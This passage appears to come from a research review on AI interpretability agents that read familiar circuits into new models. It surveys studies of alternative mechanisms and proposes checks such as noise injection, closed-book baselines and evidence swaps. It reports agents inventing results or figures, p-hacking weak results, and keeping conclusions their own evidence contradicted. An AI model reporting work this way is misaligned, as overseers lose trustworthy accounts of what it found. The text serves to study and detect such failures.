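Training can change the mechanism even when all the parts are familiar. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. Each network saw sequences from $K$ different chains, each with its own table, and had to predict the next symbol. Gibson and colleagues compared the networks with four ideal predictors:

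- *1-Gen* uses how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence so far.
- *2-Gen* uses which symbols have followed the current one so far.
- *1-Mem* uses symbol frequencies to work out which training chain produced the sequence, then applies that chain's memorised table.
- *2-Mem* does the same from pairs of neighbouring symbols.

The networks passed through stages that matched these predictors, and each stage had its own circuit. All began near 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised, first by 1-Mem and then gradually by 2-Mem. With more chains, they jumped to 2-Gen. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, 2-Gen was temporary, and a network trained for long enough would switch to 2-Mem.

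Only the 2-Gen circuit contains an induction head, along with the previous-token head it needs. The traced circuit also runs through the first MLP, which a textbook induction head does not need, but the essential computation is the same, so an agent that reported an induction head here would be right.

In the 2-Mem circuit, the first layer also attends to the previous symbol. The second layer then attends broadly over the whole sequence and computes an average,

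$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

where $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$ is a learned vector for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The average $\varphi_n$ is a *task vector*, which identifies the chain. The last MLP combines it with the current symbol to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from one chain's sequence and patched it into another's, the network predicted according to the first chain's table. An induction head's output should not behave like this, because it carries what followed one particular symbol and not the identity of the whole chain.

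The 2-Mem network predicts well from context and has a previous-token head, which is half of the familiar induction mechanism. An agent that found this head could easily assume the other half was present and report an induction head that does not exist.

Behaviour helps to distinguish the two circuits, since the 2-Mem networks failed on chains outside their training set and the 2-Gen networks did not. But Gibson and colleagues also showed with a simplified model that a task-vector circuit can, under some conditions, generalise to new chains, so success on new chains does not prove that a network uses an induction head.

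Even the random seed can affect whether a network switches to 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds and 94 chains, right at the boundary. Some switched early and others never did.

Models can also solve IOI in other ways. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the task to sequences of two names, one of them repeated, followed by a marker after which the model has to give the unrepeated name. A one-layer transformer with a single attention head did no better than chance between the two names, but with two heads it was always right.

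The first head attends to both names at the start and adds support for each. The second attends to the repeated name and the name that appears once, and writes roughly the difference between them, favouring the right answer. When the model adds the two outputs, the support for the wrong name mostly cancels. The first head does some copying, as a name mover would, but there is no earlier layer whose heads could influence it. An agent that reported GPT-2 small's sequence of duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover heads would therefore describe steps that cannot exist in this model.

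Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. In this model, the first head's output does affect where the second head attends. Removing that output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by almost 100%. This mechanism is closer to the one in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads also act through the queries of later heads.

These models are very small. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy is little evidence of how the circuit would handle other inputs. Adhikari did not test longer or more varied sentences. Still, the experiment establishes that solving IOI in a fixed template is not evidence for the published circuit.

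### Diffusion and looped models

*Diffusion language models* write text by filling in masked tokens, using the words on both sides of each gap. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models alongside ordinary transformers of the same size, and tested both on repeated random tokens. The diffusion models learned induction, which appeared abruptly during training and needed at least two layers, as in ordinary transformers.

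In the circuit's first layer, one head attends to the token before the gap and another attends to the token after it. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the matching passage elsewhere in the text and copy the missing token. Removing either first-layer head greatly weakened induction. The circuit worked about equally well whether the matching passage came before or after the gap.

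Catruna and Radoi also gave the models conflicting clues, where the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models rated the two answers about equally. Removing the previous-token head shifted them towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the next-token head did the opposite.

The second-layer heads can fairly be called induction heads, but they differ from the textbook version in how they get their query. An ordinary induction head can form its query from the current token. Here the current token is the gap, and every gap looks the same, so the first-layer heads have to supply the query as well as the key. Catruna and Radoi studied models with up to three layers and no MLPs, which isn't enough to show that large diffusion models work this way.

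Some large diffusion language models are made by further training autoregressive ones. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive transformers with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections that seemed to influence the answer most.

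On IOI, the Qwen2.5 transformer and its diffusion version, Dream, shared only 19% of their combined connections. Yet ablating these shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, whereas ablating the same number of other connections, chosen at random, left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models keep much of the inherited computation on this task. The match is incomplete, though, because some of the most influential components in Qwen clearly favoured people's names, while comparable components in Dream favoured words like "Browser" and "Kremlin". The study also compares Dream with its parent model rather than with GPT-2 small, so it does not establish that either model has the published IOI circuit.

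On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the overlap was only 0.8%. The influence-weighted average depth of the influential components moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. An agent that knew the parent model's circuits would have a useful starting point for IOI in Dream but a poor one for Countdown.

The familiar picture also seems to hold in part for *looped* models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that each pass goes through stages of processing like those an ordinary model goes through over its full depth. A description of early, middle and late stages could therefore be right for each pass but wrong for the model as a whole.

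### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may have more than one main explanation, unlike the examples so far. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied how Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, handles boundary tokens such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token writes to the state. At boundary tokens many gates open unusually wide, which Jiang and Zhang call a *state sink*.

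The name comes from the *attention sink* in transformers, where heads put much of their attention on the first token. The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read puts them somewhere harmless. That explanation does not fit Mamba-2, because its gates have no such constraint. Retrieval also depends on the heads involved. When Jiang and Zhang disabled the ones that responded specifically to the opening marker, a 2.7-billion-parameter model's success at finding a fact in a 1,024-token text fell from 30 of 30 trials to 0. Disabling the same number of other heads, matched for how strongly their gates responded overall, did not impair retrieval.

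This looks like a successful search for the circuit. But when Jiang and Zhang selected heads by a different measure, the strongest activation, they got an almost entirely different set. The two sets shared 13 of 254 heads. Disabling the first set raised the model's loss just after the opening marker by 1.70 nats more than disabling random heads did, and for the second set the figure was 2.40. (A nat is a unit of log probability. Losing one divides a token's probability by about 2.7.)

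The 13 shared heads could have been responsible for both results, so Jiang and Zhang removed them from each set and tested the rest. The two reduced sets had no heads in common, but still had effects of 6.58 and 1.68 nats on predicting newlines. In some other tests only one of the reduced sets had a clear effect, but even there the shared heads could not explain everything.

The signal used to find the first set of heads also wasn't what made them important. Disturbing their gates changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the original Mamba and four Pythia transformers, the units that Jiang and Zhang selected this way did carry the effect, so the problem may be specific to models like Mamba-2, where many channels share a gate.

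Disabling heads shows that the model relies on them, but not that either set could produce the behaviour alone, so these are not two complete circuits in the strict sense. Still, two agents could study this model, report almost entirely different heads, and both have good causal evidence. A mismatch between an agent's report and a published circuit would not by itself prove the agent wrong.

### The cases compared

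| Behaviour | Familiar account | Mechanism found | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in Mamba-370m | Name movers attend from "to" to the names and copy one | Layer 39 carries the names forward in its state | Each name enters the state one word late |
| Induction in Mamba-130m | A previous-token head, then an induction head in a later layer | The same algorithm, with a convolution and a state in one layer | Patching the state's input matters at the token after B, not at B |
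| Associative recall in small Mamba models | Induction across two layers | Induction inside one layer | The convolution moves the key to the next key, not to the value |
| Predicting memorised Markov chains | Induction head | Task vector that identifies the chain | The second layer attends broadly, and swapping the vector swaps the chain |
| Predicting new Markov chains | Induction head | Induction head | The second layer attends to symbols that followed the current one before |
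| Simplified IOI in a one-layer transformer | Several kinds of head working in sequence | Two heads whose outputs add up | One head writes the sum of the names and the other their difference |
| Induction in small diffusion models | Previous-token head and induction head | Both present, along with next-token heads | Copying works from later text as well as earlier text |
| IOI in transformers converted to diffusion | The parent model's circuit | Much of it kept, with less name-specific components in Dream | Ablating the shared connections does far more damage than ablating others |
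| Boundary tokens in Mamba-2 | Heads with nothing to read settle on a harmless token | Different sets of heads that do important work | Disabling the heads stops retrieval, and a nearly separate set has a similar effect on the loss |

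## Why would an agent keep a familiar explanation against its evidence?

An agent can settle on a familiar but wrong explanation without making any mistake in its reasoning, if it starts out too confident and chooses a test that many other mechanisms would also pass. Agents also make plain mistakes, such as recording a result that contradicts their explanation and reporting the explanation anyway.

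### Good reasoning from a bad starting point

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis $H$ and a test result $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, or how likely $H$ seemed before the test. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, or how much more likely the result is if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false.

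In an invented example, an agent wants to know whether a new model contains an induction head. Nearly every transformer it has read about contains one, so it starts with a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. It runs a test that is three times as likely to pass if the head is there as if it isn't, and the test passes. The odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96, and the agent reports an induction head.

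But if the model has a new architecture, 0.3 might be a more reasonable starting point. The same result would then raise the odds from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, a probability of about 0.56. Both calculations are correct, but the agent wrongly carried over a prior from a different kind of model and chose a test so weak that the prior largely determined the answer. If the test had been thirty times more likely to pass with the head present than without it, the choice of prior would hardly matter, because the two starting points would lead to 0.996 and 0.93.

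Even a failed test might not change the agent's mind. Suppose the weak test passes 90% of the time when the head is there and 30% of the time when it isn't. A failure is then seven times as likely without the head, which lowers the agent's starting odds from 9 to 1 to 9 to 7. The agent could still reasonably think an induction head was slightly more likely than not.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternatives the agent has considered. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks, for example, a previous-token head is almost no evidence for an induction head, because the task-vector circuit has a previous-token head too. An agent that hadn't considered task vectors would mistake this for strong evidence.

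Repeating a weak test can make an agent overconfident. Batches of similar prompts aren't independent tests, because whatever let a look-alike pass on the first batch will probably let it pass on the others. If the sceptical agent treats four passes as independent, it will multiply the odds by 81 and move from 0.3 to 0.97, with little more evidence than it had after the first batch.

### Can language models update correctly?

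Recent models can do this kind of calculation well when given the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins, each with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. They told the models the prior probability of each class and the exact chances of every experimental result. The models chose experiments and reported new probabilities as results came in.

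When the five models had to answer without reasoning first, they all ended up giving the right class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the ideal agent's probabilities, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched them throughout.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed to run a simulation, but had no way to run one and reported made-up output. Once it could run Python, it wrote the simulation and matched the ideal agent.

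Bad arithmetic is therefore an unlikely cause of projection in a current agent that can reason and run code. But the protein task supplied the prior and the likelihoods, which an interpretability agent has to estimate itself. For example, nobody has published the probability that a name mover passes a given test in a diffusion model. Filbry and colleagues also had models play twenty questions about animals, where the models had to produce their own hypotheses and estimate the likelihoods. Reasoning helped again, but only Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates, and only for about ten questions.

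Consistency also depended on asking the questions in one conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every model and rule. Within one conversation, the newer models were mostly consistent. Haklay and colleagues' agent explains each component independently, so its explanations of different heads may be inconsistent with each other.

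Some research systems don't update their beliefs at all. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this problem in AutoDiscovery, which looks for surprising hypotheses. The system judged surprise against a language model's original beliefs, even when earlier experiments should have changed them, so some findings looked new when past results already implied them. Including the earlier results brought the model's beliefs closer to what the experiments supported.

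### Familiar laws with something changed

The closest measured analogue to projection comes from the natural sciences. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took published formulas from 118 research problems, changed their structure (usually by adding terms), and built simulators that followed the changed formulas. Agents based on fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, could query each simulator a limited number of times and then had to state its law. Huang and colleagues also checked which of the original formulas each model could write down closed-book, from a description of the variables alone.

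All fourteen models knew 11 of the formulas, and none knew 46 others. Agents recovered the published part of the law in 92% of runs on the 11 familiar formulas, compared with 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. But they recovered the complete law in only 12% to 13% of runs, whether or not the original was familiar. The clearest case is the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light. Every model found the textbook form, but none found the complete altered law.

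Memory helped the agents find the familiar part of a law, but it did not visibly help with the rest. Of the runs that found the published part, roughly one in seven also found the complete law when the formula was familiar to all the models, and roughly one in five when it was familiar to none. This may be because agents tend to stop looking once a familiar formula fits reasonably well. But the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty, and the simulators added noise that could hide a small term. Stronger models also do much better. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of its runs, and in 39% of those on the unfamiliar problems.

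Agents may fail more because they don't think of the right alternative than because they cling to a familiar law. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of real and altered laws. Some tasks gave no candidate laws, while others gave the agent a formula that blended the real and altered laws through a single unknown number, so it only had to find out which law applied.

On altered versions of laws from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra reached accurate predictions within eight experiments in only 30.6% of attempts when it was given no candidate laws. When it was given both the real law and the altered one, it succeeded after a single experiment in over 95% of attempts. It readily gave up the real law once it knew the alternative.

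Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with real laws may keep models from accepting altered ones. Given four observations of a well-known historical law, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact equation 66.7% of the time for the real version and never for the altered version. But the altered equations may also be harder to identify from so little data. Across the benchmark, 48% of GPT-6 Astra's failures were failures to recover the exact equation, which Zhao and colleagues count separately from getting the relation wrong.

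An interpretability agent could have the same difficulty. Haklay and colleagues' agent has to state three to five hypotheses in every round, which should make it harder to fix on one idea. But if all of them are versions of "a late head copies the answer", the agent will only select the best version, even if it updates perfectly on the evidence.

### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to working out the structure of an unknown molecule. The circuits in one domain, circuit inference, are networks of electrical resistors, not the neural network circuits studied in interpretability.

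To study the agents' reasoning, they took a balanced sample of the written records, or *traces*, of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and marked how the steps were connected, for instance where a result contradicted a hypothesis. A program could then search these connections for particular patterns. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time.

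| What the agent did | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Collected evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a hypothesis because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures overstate the problem. A trace counts towards the 68% if it contains even one unused result, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and performed best, yet 81% of its traces had an unused result, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. An agent whose first hypothesis was right also had no reason to revise it.

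In a more relevant pattern, the agent notes a contradiction and never resolves it. This happened in 23% of traces for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS. The figures for individual models are rough, because the text and table in the paper's appendix give quite different values for some patterns.

In one such trace, Claude had to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms are in each kind of position. Claude suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a six-hydrogen signal where the real one had a three-hydrogen signal, and Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are only approximate.

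An interpretability agent could easily do the same. If disabling a supposed name mover head has little effect, the agent can say that backup heads took over. That explanation would be true in GPT-2 small, which makes it a tempting excuse in a model where nobody has found backup heads.

Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 research tasks. In each run, the agent reviewed its own report. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, it found a critical problem during this review but left its conclusion unchanged. In 60.8%, it didn't address contrary evidence. One agent, forecasting heating and cooling demand, noticed that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line fix. It still opened its abstract with the claim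 that the broken baseline undermined.

Another AI agent made these judgements, with access to each run's code, data and logs. It agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of labels that the 82.5% figure comes from, because these labels require judging the self-awareness of the agent being assessed.

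Better models did make up fewer results. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. But claims that went beyond the agent's work were about equally common in all eight systems. If interpretability is similar, a newer agent will rarely invent an attention pattern, but it may still draw conclusions that the pattern doesn't support.

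Fei and colleagues also point out that some failures leave no sign in the trace. A reviewer can see when an agent records a contradiction and ignores it, but if the agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, the trace contains nothing to compare the first one with.

### Wrong hints and wasted work

An agent's starting point can also determine which evidence it finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and gave agents a search tool and a question to answer. In some trials, the user also gave a wrong name that they believed was the answer, but said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check.

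This hint lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The models that lost accuracy did so in different ways. With the hint, GPT-5.6 Sol was 41 percentage points less likely to find any document supporting the right answer, but it never followed the hint after opening one. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such a document but still followed the hint in 45% of those trials. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that searched for the suggested name would mostly get documents about that name, even if it had no preference for that answer.

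Something similar could happen when an agent studies a neural network. An agent looking for induction heads would start with repeated random tokens and attention patterns. It might never swap a task vector between two sequences, the test that exposed the other mechanism in Gibson and colleagues' networks.

In these trials the wrong idea came from the user, whereas an agent that reads a known circuit into a model often gets the idea from its own training. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to write down their own first guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so some of the damage from the hint may have come from deference to the user. An interpretability agent could show the same deference if its instructions name the mechanism to look for. But the agents knew nothing about these fictional people, so they had little reason to keep their own guesses. An agent might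 find it harder to give up a guess based on dozens of papers.

The steps already in an agent's history can also keep it on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a history of ten search steps that led nowhere, and others with ten irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after the irrelevant steps, but in only 23.5% after the failed search. The difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven other models, and there was none for MiniMax M2.5.

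Ríos-García and colleagues tried a stronger version of this by replaying nearly all the steps of a failed run before letting the agent continue. The success rate fell to 12% or less when the task was to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution, but stayed at 40% or above when the task was to build a machine-learning model. They conclude that faulty reasoning strongly anchors the agent, although in the ion task the replayed steps would also have used up some of a limited sample.

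### Do these results apply to interpretability?

The direct reports from interpretability are less systematic. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* is a blog post by an interpretability company about several months of using its own agents. Goodfire found them biased towards optimism, and describes three habits:

- *Shortcutting* means cutting corners to produce a result. For example, an agent that couldn't download a dataset might draw a figure of the trend it expected to see.
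- *P-hacking* here means presenting weak or negative results favourably. An agent might call an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" (F1 is a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), or build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked.
- *"Eureka"-ing* means taking a bug for a discovery, such as accepting 100% accuracy at face value.

Goodfire's post reports practitioners' experience, without counts or comparisons. It mentions Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and Goodfire expects many of these habits to disappear as models improve. Still, the first habit is very close to projection, because the agent reports what it expected instead of what it measured. The other two would make it easier for an agent to keep a familiar explanation after a bad experiment.

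Goodfire also describes a success that is hard to interpret. It asked its agent to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The agent picked one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, which researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described in a preprint. The agent may have found the feature in the data, or its language model may have been trained on the preprint, or both.

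Interpretability agents may well do better than the agents in chemistry, because their experiments are cheap and can be repeated without using up a sample. Haklay and colleagues' agent also has to read its latest results before it states any hypotheses, which makes it less likely to start by writing down a remembered circuit and ignoring the data.

A hypothesis that starts from the data can still be wrong, and the agent then has to give it up. The agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study formed hypotheses from evidence in 65% of traces but often failed to test or revise them.

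Wrong explanations may also be harder to notice in interpretability than in chemistry. A proposed molecular structure implies a specific spectrum, so a signal from three hydrogens where there should be six is an obvious problem. An explanation like "this head moves information about names" is so vague that almost any result can seem to fit it. An agent could keep that explanation through a dozen experiments without noticing a contradiction.

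## Does the agent's answer change when its evidence changes?

A reviewer can test whether an agent's explanation depends on its experimental results by changing the results, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the explanation changes.

### Adding noise to the measurements

Haklay and colleagues did this on the IOI task, after they had found that Claude could recite most of the circuit. Whenever their agent asked for a measurement, they mixed the real result with a scrambled copy:

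$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original} + \alpha\times\text{permuted}$$

The permuted copy contains the same numbers in a random order. They shuffled the weights across positions for attention patterns, the probabilities across the vocabulary for the logit lens, and the changes in each token's probability for activation patching. At α = 0 the agent gets the real results, and at α = 1 it gets only noise. They tested α at 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds for each value, and did the same for the one-shot system.

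For both systems, accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially at higher values. If Claude had been answering purely from memory, accuracy should have stayed high even at α = 1, because the agent still knew each head's layer and number and could see the example sentences, and Claude had needed little more than that to recite the circuit. Memory therefore can't fully explain the agent's scores.

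Memory could still be part of the explanation. Haklay and colleagues say the flat stretch at lower noise could mean either that the systems fell back on memory or that they recovered the structure of the real results through the noise.

The second reading is quite plausible. Suppose a head puts 81% of its attention on "Joseph". At α = 0.6, "Joseph" keeps about 32%, while the shuffled copy puts about 49% on a random position. In a single sentence, the false peak is larger. But if each result is shuffled separately, the false peak lands somewhere different each time, while the real one is always on the person who isn't giving. The logit lens is even easier to read, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a shuffled peak will nearly always land on a word unrelated to the sentence. By the same arithmetic, some signal survives even at α = 0.9, so accuracy seems to have dropped before the information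 was gone.

Memory could also help an agent identify components in noisy data. An agent that expects a name mover needs less data to recognise one, but it would still fail once the noise became strong enough. The experiment can't distinguish this use of memory from ordinary good analysis.

The agent could still have had an answer in memory despite the drop at high noise. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested question-answering agents with the same prompt and tools, varying only what the search tool returned. On questions that combine facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with real search results, 52.7 with no results, and 2.8 with irrelevant paragraphs. It evidently knew many of the answers but gave wrong ones when it was shown irrelevant paragraphs. GPT-4o is an old model, but Claude could have done something similar at α = 1. A run in which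 the tools returned nothing would have helped settle this, but Haklay and colleagues tested recall only in a separate prompt, outside the agent's usual loop.

### Asking for an answer before the experiments

A closed-book answer is the cheapest check to add to an agent's work on an unfamiliar model:

1. Give the agent the task, the example prompts and the list of components, and ask for the role of each component with a probability. Ideally, run the usual loop with tools that return no data, as Zhang and colleagues did.
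2. Repeat this a few times to see how much the answers vary on their own.
3. Run the real experiments in a fresh session, so that the agent doesn't see its earlier guesses and feel bound by them.
4. Have a judge compare the final explanations with the closed-book ones.

If an explanation changes by more than the usual variation, the experiments probably changed it. If it stays the same, the agent may have ignored the results, or the results may have confirmed a good guess. For example, an agent that expects an induction head in a new transformer will give the same answer before and after the experiments, whether it finds a real one or reads one into the model by mistake. The comparison is therefore most useful when the closed-book answer conflicts with the data.

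Closed-book baselines have already exposed a problem with another interpretability method. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied *verbalisers*, which are language models that read another model's activations and describe them in words. A verbaliser built on Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of a set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The same model also scored 64% when it was given only the original text. With Ministral, the verbaliser scored 61% and the text-only baseline scored 68%. High scores on these questions were therefore not evidence that the verbaliser had read anything from the activations.

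The recall test on IOI is the nearest published equivalent for interpretability agents. Nobody seems to have reported closed-book answers alongside an agent's findings on a model that was new to it.

### Giving one component's evidence under another's name

A closed-book comparison is ambiguous when the answer doesn't change. Swapping evidence between components avoids this, because the evidence and the agent's expectations then point to different answers. This design is a proposal, as no published study seems to have tried it on an interpretability agent:

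1. Run the agent normally on components A and B, several times each. Keep the pair only if the agent consistently gives them different roles.
2. Start a new run labelled as A in which every tool returns B's results, including for any experiments the agent asks for later.
3. Do the same with the labels reversed.
4. Have a judge, who can't see the labels, compare the new explanations with the agent's original ones.

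This test doesn't require knowing the components' true roles, because it compares the agent's answers with its own earlier ones. If the agent sees B's evidence labelled A and gives its earlier explanation of B, it followed the evidence. If it gives its earlier explanation of A, it followed the label, either because it remembers something about A or because it has a general expectation, such as that late heads copy names. It may also give a third explanation.

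Heads 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small would be a good pair to swap, provided the agent can tell them apart. They are in the same layer and attend in the same way, but 10.0 is a name mover and 10.7 is a negative name mover. If the agent sees 10.7's results labeled as 10.0 and still reports that the head promotes the right name, it has ignored the logit lens results. Swapping heads between distant layers would be less fair, because the layer number is real evidence. A head in layer 0 has no earlier heads to read from, so the agent would be right to doubt that it was an S-inhibition head.

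Li and colleagues ran a similar test on verbalisers. They invented 72 people whose countries, favourite foods and so on fitted their names, then shuffled these facts so they no longer fitted. They trained a target model on the shuffled version and asked a verbaliser to read each person's country from the target's activations. Its answers matched the shuffled country 3% of the time and the original country 94% of the time. The verbaliser had not been trained on either version, so its answers were apparently guesses based on the names.

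The activations may not have encoded the country clearly, which would partly explain this. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on a target's activations identified the right country only 18% of the time, with at most ten countries to choose from. Another of Li and colleagues' tests avoids this problem. They taught a verbaliser about people from a fantasy world, then used it on a target model that had never learned about them. The verbaliser still named the right favourite food 45% of the time. It was reporting its own knowledge as the target's, which is the same kind of error as projection but involves facts instead of circuits.

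### Reading the counts from a swap test

Suppose a reviewer swaps 20 components and gets the following counts. The numbers are invented.

| The agent's answer | Count | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 13 | 43% to 82% |
| Follows the label | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| Neither | 3 | 5% to 36% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples:

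$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is 20 and $z$ is 1.96. The agent clearly uses its evidence a good deal, but the test can't distinguish an agent that follows the label one time in ten from one that does so four times in ten. The uncertainty is also larger than the table shows, because the 20 components come from one model and were swapped in pairs, so they are not independent trials.

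The number of "neither" answers should be compared with how often the agent changes its explanation when nothing has been swapped. If it does so for about 3 components in 20, then 3 "neither" answers here are unremarkable.

The four answers that follow the label could also be accidents. If there are six possible roles, an answer that doesn't follow the evidence must be one of the other five. If each of the seven such answers were equally likely to be any of those five, four or more would match the label about 3% of the time. The label probably had some influence, although real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. An agent that says "name mover" whenever it is unsure will often match the label if many of the labels are "name mover".

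The traces for those four cases are worth reading to check how clear the evidence was. If another reader who sees the same results without a label also can't tell what the component does, it was reasonable for the agent to rely on the label.

Even if none of the 20 answers followed the label, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 73 swapped components, with none of the answers following the label.

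### What if the agent notices?

An agent that notices a swap may reject the false results and report what it expected to find. In the table, this looks the same as following the label out of habit.

Whether an agent accepts a swapped result may depend on whether it can check the result itself. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that models often corrected a tool's output without saying so when they could recompute it, and trusted it almost completely when they couldn't. Haklay and colleagues' agent can't work out an attention pattern without its tools, so it would probably accept a swapped one. An agent with direct access to the weights could rerun the measurement and discover the swap.

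In *When Tools Lie* (2026), mathematical agents received plausible but false tool outputs, nearly always on their first tool call. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet. Some agents may have used the tools and caught the error, but a reviewer who saw only their mostly correct final answers might conclude that they had ignored the tools.

A swap that covers only the first few results would test very little. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with real search results and 4.7 when all the results were wrong. When only an early result was wrong and later searches could return real pages, it scored 39.1. The agent should also be able to report that its data look inconsistent, and the reviewer should count those reports separately.

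### Hiding the familiar names

Familiar names can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the evidence is in its prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The code returns 2 to 11, because it treats "max" as the size of the range, not its upper end. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

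A similar test for an interpretability agent would hide the names that might prompt it to recall a circuit. This is also a proposal:

1. Remove the target model's name, and replace layer and head numbers with random codes.
2. Write new example prompts that need the same computation but don't resemble the published ones. For IOI, this means avoiding two people at a shop and a drink.
3. Run the agent, and compare its explanations with those from an undisguised run.
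4. Ask the agent afterwards which model and task it thinks it was studying.

If the explanations from the disguised and undisguised runs agree, and the agent didn't recognise the task, the explanations don't depend on the names. But if the agent reports a name mover in the undisguised run and a head that copies some earlier word in the disguised one, the names probably led it to claim that the head is specific to people. The reviewer should then ask which experiment supports that claim.

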